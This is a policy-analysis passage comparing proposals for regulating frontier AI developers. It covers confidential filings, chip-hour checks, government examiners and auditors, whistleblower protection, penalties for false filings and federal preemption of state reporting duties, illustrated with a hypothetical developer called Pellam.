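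| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who would see the disclosures | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI's blueprint | Advocacy proposal | A federal regulator; the public would see some summaries and combined reports | Covered, compulsory |
| IFP's recommendations | Advocacy proposal | Mostly the public | Covered, voluntary |
| The March metrics paper | Research proposal | Governments | Covered |
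| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | House bill, not enacted | Consumers and the FTC | Apparently not covered |
| AI Systems Transparency Act | Senate bill, not enacted | Apparently the public | Apparently not covered |

ARI supports the House bill, which fits its general position that the public should know about the products people use and the government should know about the research behind them.

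### Records and examiners

ARI's penalty for failing to keep the records behind a filing would apply even if the filing was accurate. Otherwise, a company with a doubtful figure could delete the logs, and an examiner would have nothing to check the figure against.

Some checks are simple arithmetic. Pellam reported 200 million chip-hours for January to March, a period of 90 days or 2,160 hours. Suppose its invoices and equipment records show that it had 120,000 chips:

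> 120,000 × 2,160 ≈ 259 million chip-hours available
>
> 259 million − 200 million = 59 million chip-hours not in the filing

The difference might come from serving customers, repairs and idle time, or from a research cluster that Pellam left out. The examiner would ask for the logs of those 59 million hours. Nuclear inspectors treat a gap between declared and measured material in roughly the same way.

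Chip records can't show whether anyone read the code, so ARI also wants people to inspect how a company works. It proposes a dedicated government team, modeled on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks. The team would examine each developer's safety practices while other federal staff tested its models. ARI wants both because each could find problems the other would miss. Tests might show that a model had crossed a threshold and the company had done nothing about it, and an examination might show that the company never ran the tests it had promised.

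The main attraction of the bank-examination model is probably that an examiner who visits the same institution for years learns what its normal figures look like. If Pellam's reviewers suddenly approved twice as much work in the same hours, a team that knew them would notice sooner than a new team. Familiarity can also make examiners too sympathetic, so ARI would rotate examination teams and restrict examiners' moves into jobs at companies they had examined.

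### Outside auditors

ARI would let private firms share some of this work later, if enough competent ones exist. At first the government would do every examination. In the second phase, a government-accredited firm chosen by the developer would examine each area of risk alongside the government. In the third, two accredited firms would do so, one chosen by the developer and one by the government. The government would keep a share of the examinations throughout, and it alone would decide whether a company's framework was good enough.

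The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. Those firms are paid by the companies they audit, so they have a reason to be lenient. ARI would pass developers' fees through a regulator-run fund and cap how much of an auditor's revenue could come from any one developer. The cap is hard to set if there are only six developers, since an auditor with two of them as clients might earn half its income from each.

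According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to submit their most powerful models to independent evaluation and publish the findings of their own tests. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that laboratories might pay the evaluators' salaries. ARI's fund would still use developers' money, but it would make it harder for a developer to punish a critical auditor by withholding a fee.

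With so few developers, private auditors may not be needed. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June, Khan (2026) suggests that a government-run assessment of about five laboratories could be faster and more independent than a new private auditing industry. ARI takes a similar view for its first phase and expects to need outside firms only if the volume of work grows.

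Illinois's SB 315 will require annual outside audits from 2028, making Illinois the first of the three states with frontier laws to make them compulsory. The act does not require companies to report regular figures on automation, so auditors will have none to verify. The audits could still affect a pipeline, depending on what the auditor tests. OpenAI's framework, which draws on the Illinois act among others, also calls for annual audits. Khan points out that these would test whether a company followed its own framework. They would not test whether its public reports were complete or its redactions justified.

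If the Illinois audits work in the same way, much will depend on how the developer worded its promises. An auditor could catch Pellam if its framework said that people would examine half of all changes to training code, but a review rate of 5% might pass if the framework promised only "appropriate human oversight". Because the audits are yearly, Pellam could also change its approval procedure the week after the auditor left, and the next auditor would find out almost twelve months later.

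### People inside the company

IFP wants CAISI to place staff in the laboratories, where they would learn about major research projects, internal deployments and attitudes to risk. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit independent evaluators. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the promise but asked the government to make it enforceable. Common Dreams reports that Amodei's outline of 30 November would put embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" into law.

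Staff embedded with the engineers could notice things that filings don't cover, such as reviewers approving changes during meetings. But Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed how much the terms of access matter. A law could let embedded staff send everything to the regulator and give the company a say only over what the public sees.

Employees already have that kind of access, and some of them will know when a filing is wrong. Under the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, they could warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer, and anyone who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026). An engineer earning $400,000 a year who was out of work for 18 months could receive $1.2 million in back pay. That may not persuade someone to report a false filing if their unvested shares are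 worth far more.

Contracts are another obstacle. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites claims that companies use restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, which discourage current and former staff from going to the government. The bill's sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, reportedly planned to advance it in September, but it has not become law. California's SB 53 already gives some protection to employees who reasonably believe their company's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law.

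Compulsory filings would strengthen these protections. Once the law requires a figure, filing a false one is illegal, and an engineer who reports it would more clearly qualify for protection. But she can only report it if she has seen the filing, and confidentiality could hide it from the people best able to spot an error. A developer should therefore have to show each part of a filing to the staff whose work it describes.

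### False filings and truthful ones

ARI's penalty for "knowingly false statements" could be hard to apply. Suppose Pellam's filing for April to June states that people examined half the changes to training code. The staff who wrote it had copied the old rate, but the engineers knew the rate had been 5% since May. Nobody lied, so it would be unclear whether the company had made a knowingly false statement. A regulator could avoid an argument over whose knowledge counts by requiring a named officer to certify that she had asked the responsible teams. ARI already wants each developer to name an officer responsible for its safety framework.

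The blueprint does not put an amount on the penalty. The right amount depends on how likely the regulator is to catch a false filing. If hiding a fall in human review is worth $50 million to Pellam, a fine deters it only above these levels:

> 10% chance of detection: $50 million ÷ 0.1 = $500 million
>
> 50% chance of detection: $50 million ÷ 0.5 = $100 million

A company may also fear for its reputation, so the real figures could be lower. But the example shows why a law with weak inspections needs very large fines, which courts and legislators may be reluctant to impose.

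ARI's protection for truthful disclosures is narrow. If Pellam promised in its framework that people would examine 50% of changes, then truthfully reported that they had examined 5%, the regulator could still act on the broken promise and demand more detailed filings in future. This limit seems right, because wider immunity would let a company escape any obligation by admitting that it had ignored it. But a company that expects the regulator to act will still be tempted to make its practices sound better than they are.

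### Federal filings and state duties

A developer could soon owe reports to California, New York, Illinois and a federal regulator. ARI would let a federal filing satisfy a state requirement only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. Other state laws would stay in force, and a company that complied with the federal rules could still be sued under state law.

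Pellam would therefore still send California its summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, because a table of chip-hours covers different conduct. The case would be harder if New York used its rulemaking power to make companies publish their review rates, which ARI's regulator would already have received in confidence. Pellam could argue that it had disclosed the rates to a competent authority, and New York could answer that confidential disclosure protects the public less than publication does. New York seems to have the better argument, but Congress could settle the question with one sentence of legislation.

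Anthropic's draft goes further and would override certain state laws, including California's. In June the company wrote that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so the disagreement is partly about whether the draft is strong enough. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged Senate leaders to set minimum federal standards and let states add to them.

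Khan identifies a timing problem in OpenAI's framework that could affect any bill of this type. Congress can preempt a state law on the day it passes a federal one, but the new regulator may need years to develop its measurements. If a federal act displaced state reporting duties in March 2027 and the first federal filings were due 18 months later, no office would receive reports until September 2028. If the recent trend continues, Anthropic's automation index could change drastically in that time. ARI's approach avoids the gap because it keeps each state duty in force until a federal duty exists to replace it.

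### Would the regulator act, and would companies write less?

The most serious objection to confidential filings is that an official might read about a dangerous pipeline and do nothing. ARI's blueprint allows this, because it says only that the regulator "may" examine a developer whose filing warrants a closer look, and that the findings "can" lead to tighter reporting. A regulator that is short of staff, or under an administration that dislikes regulation, could act on none of the filings and still publish its combined report on time. Good data can go unused for years, as it did with the near misses around Reagan National Airport.

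Publishing the filings would help because officials who ignored a warning would have to explain why, but it wouldn't guarantee action. The Hugging Face attack was public knowledge in July, and by the end of November Congress had passed no law in response. The attack did lead to letters, bills and a federal task force, none of which a confidential report would have prompted so quickly.

Congress could get some of this effect without publishing the filings. It could require the regulator to record a decision on every early filing within 30 days and send the record to the responsible committees. The regulator could also publish counts of the filings it received and the actions it took, for instance 24 regular filings, nine early ones, two examinations opened and one change ordered. If the counts showed nine early filings and no examinations, outsiders could ask why without having read the filings.

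The corresponding objection to making filings public is that companies will disclose less, and there is good evidence for it. Public reports of cyber incidents to the SEC often contained little beyond the minimum. Khan notes that OpenAI's framework would let a developer redact its own reports to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information, categories that could cover almost anything. She suggests filing a complete version with a regulator, which could check what the public version left out, and appointing someone to settle disputes over redactions.

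Publication would probably distort companies' descriptions more than their numbers. If Pellam had to explain publicly how it supervises its agents, its lawyers would write a paragraph about robust oversight. They could not do the same with a required figure for the share of changes that people examined. They might try to count in a more flattering way, but an examiner with the records could catch that. It therefore makes sense to keep the candid descriptions confidential and publish each company's main shares and review rates, perhaps six months late so that they are less useful to rivals.

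Anthropic published its August automation index in September, though no law required it to. This suggests that old shares are not commercially sensitive, but ARI would object that they are.
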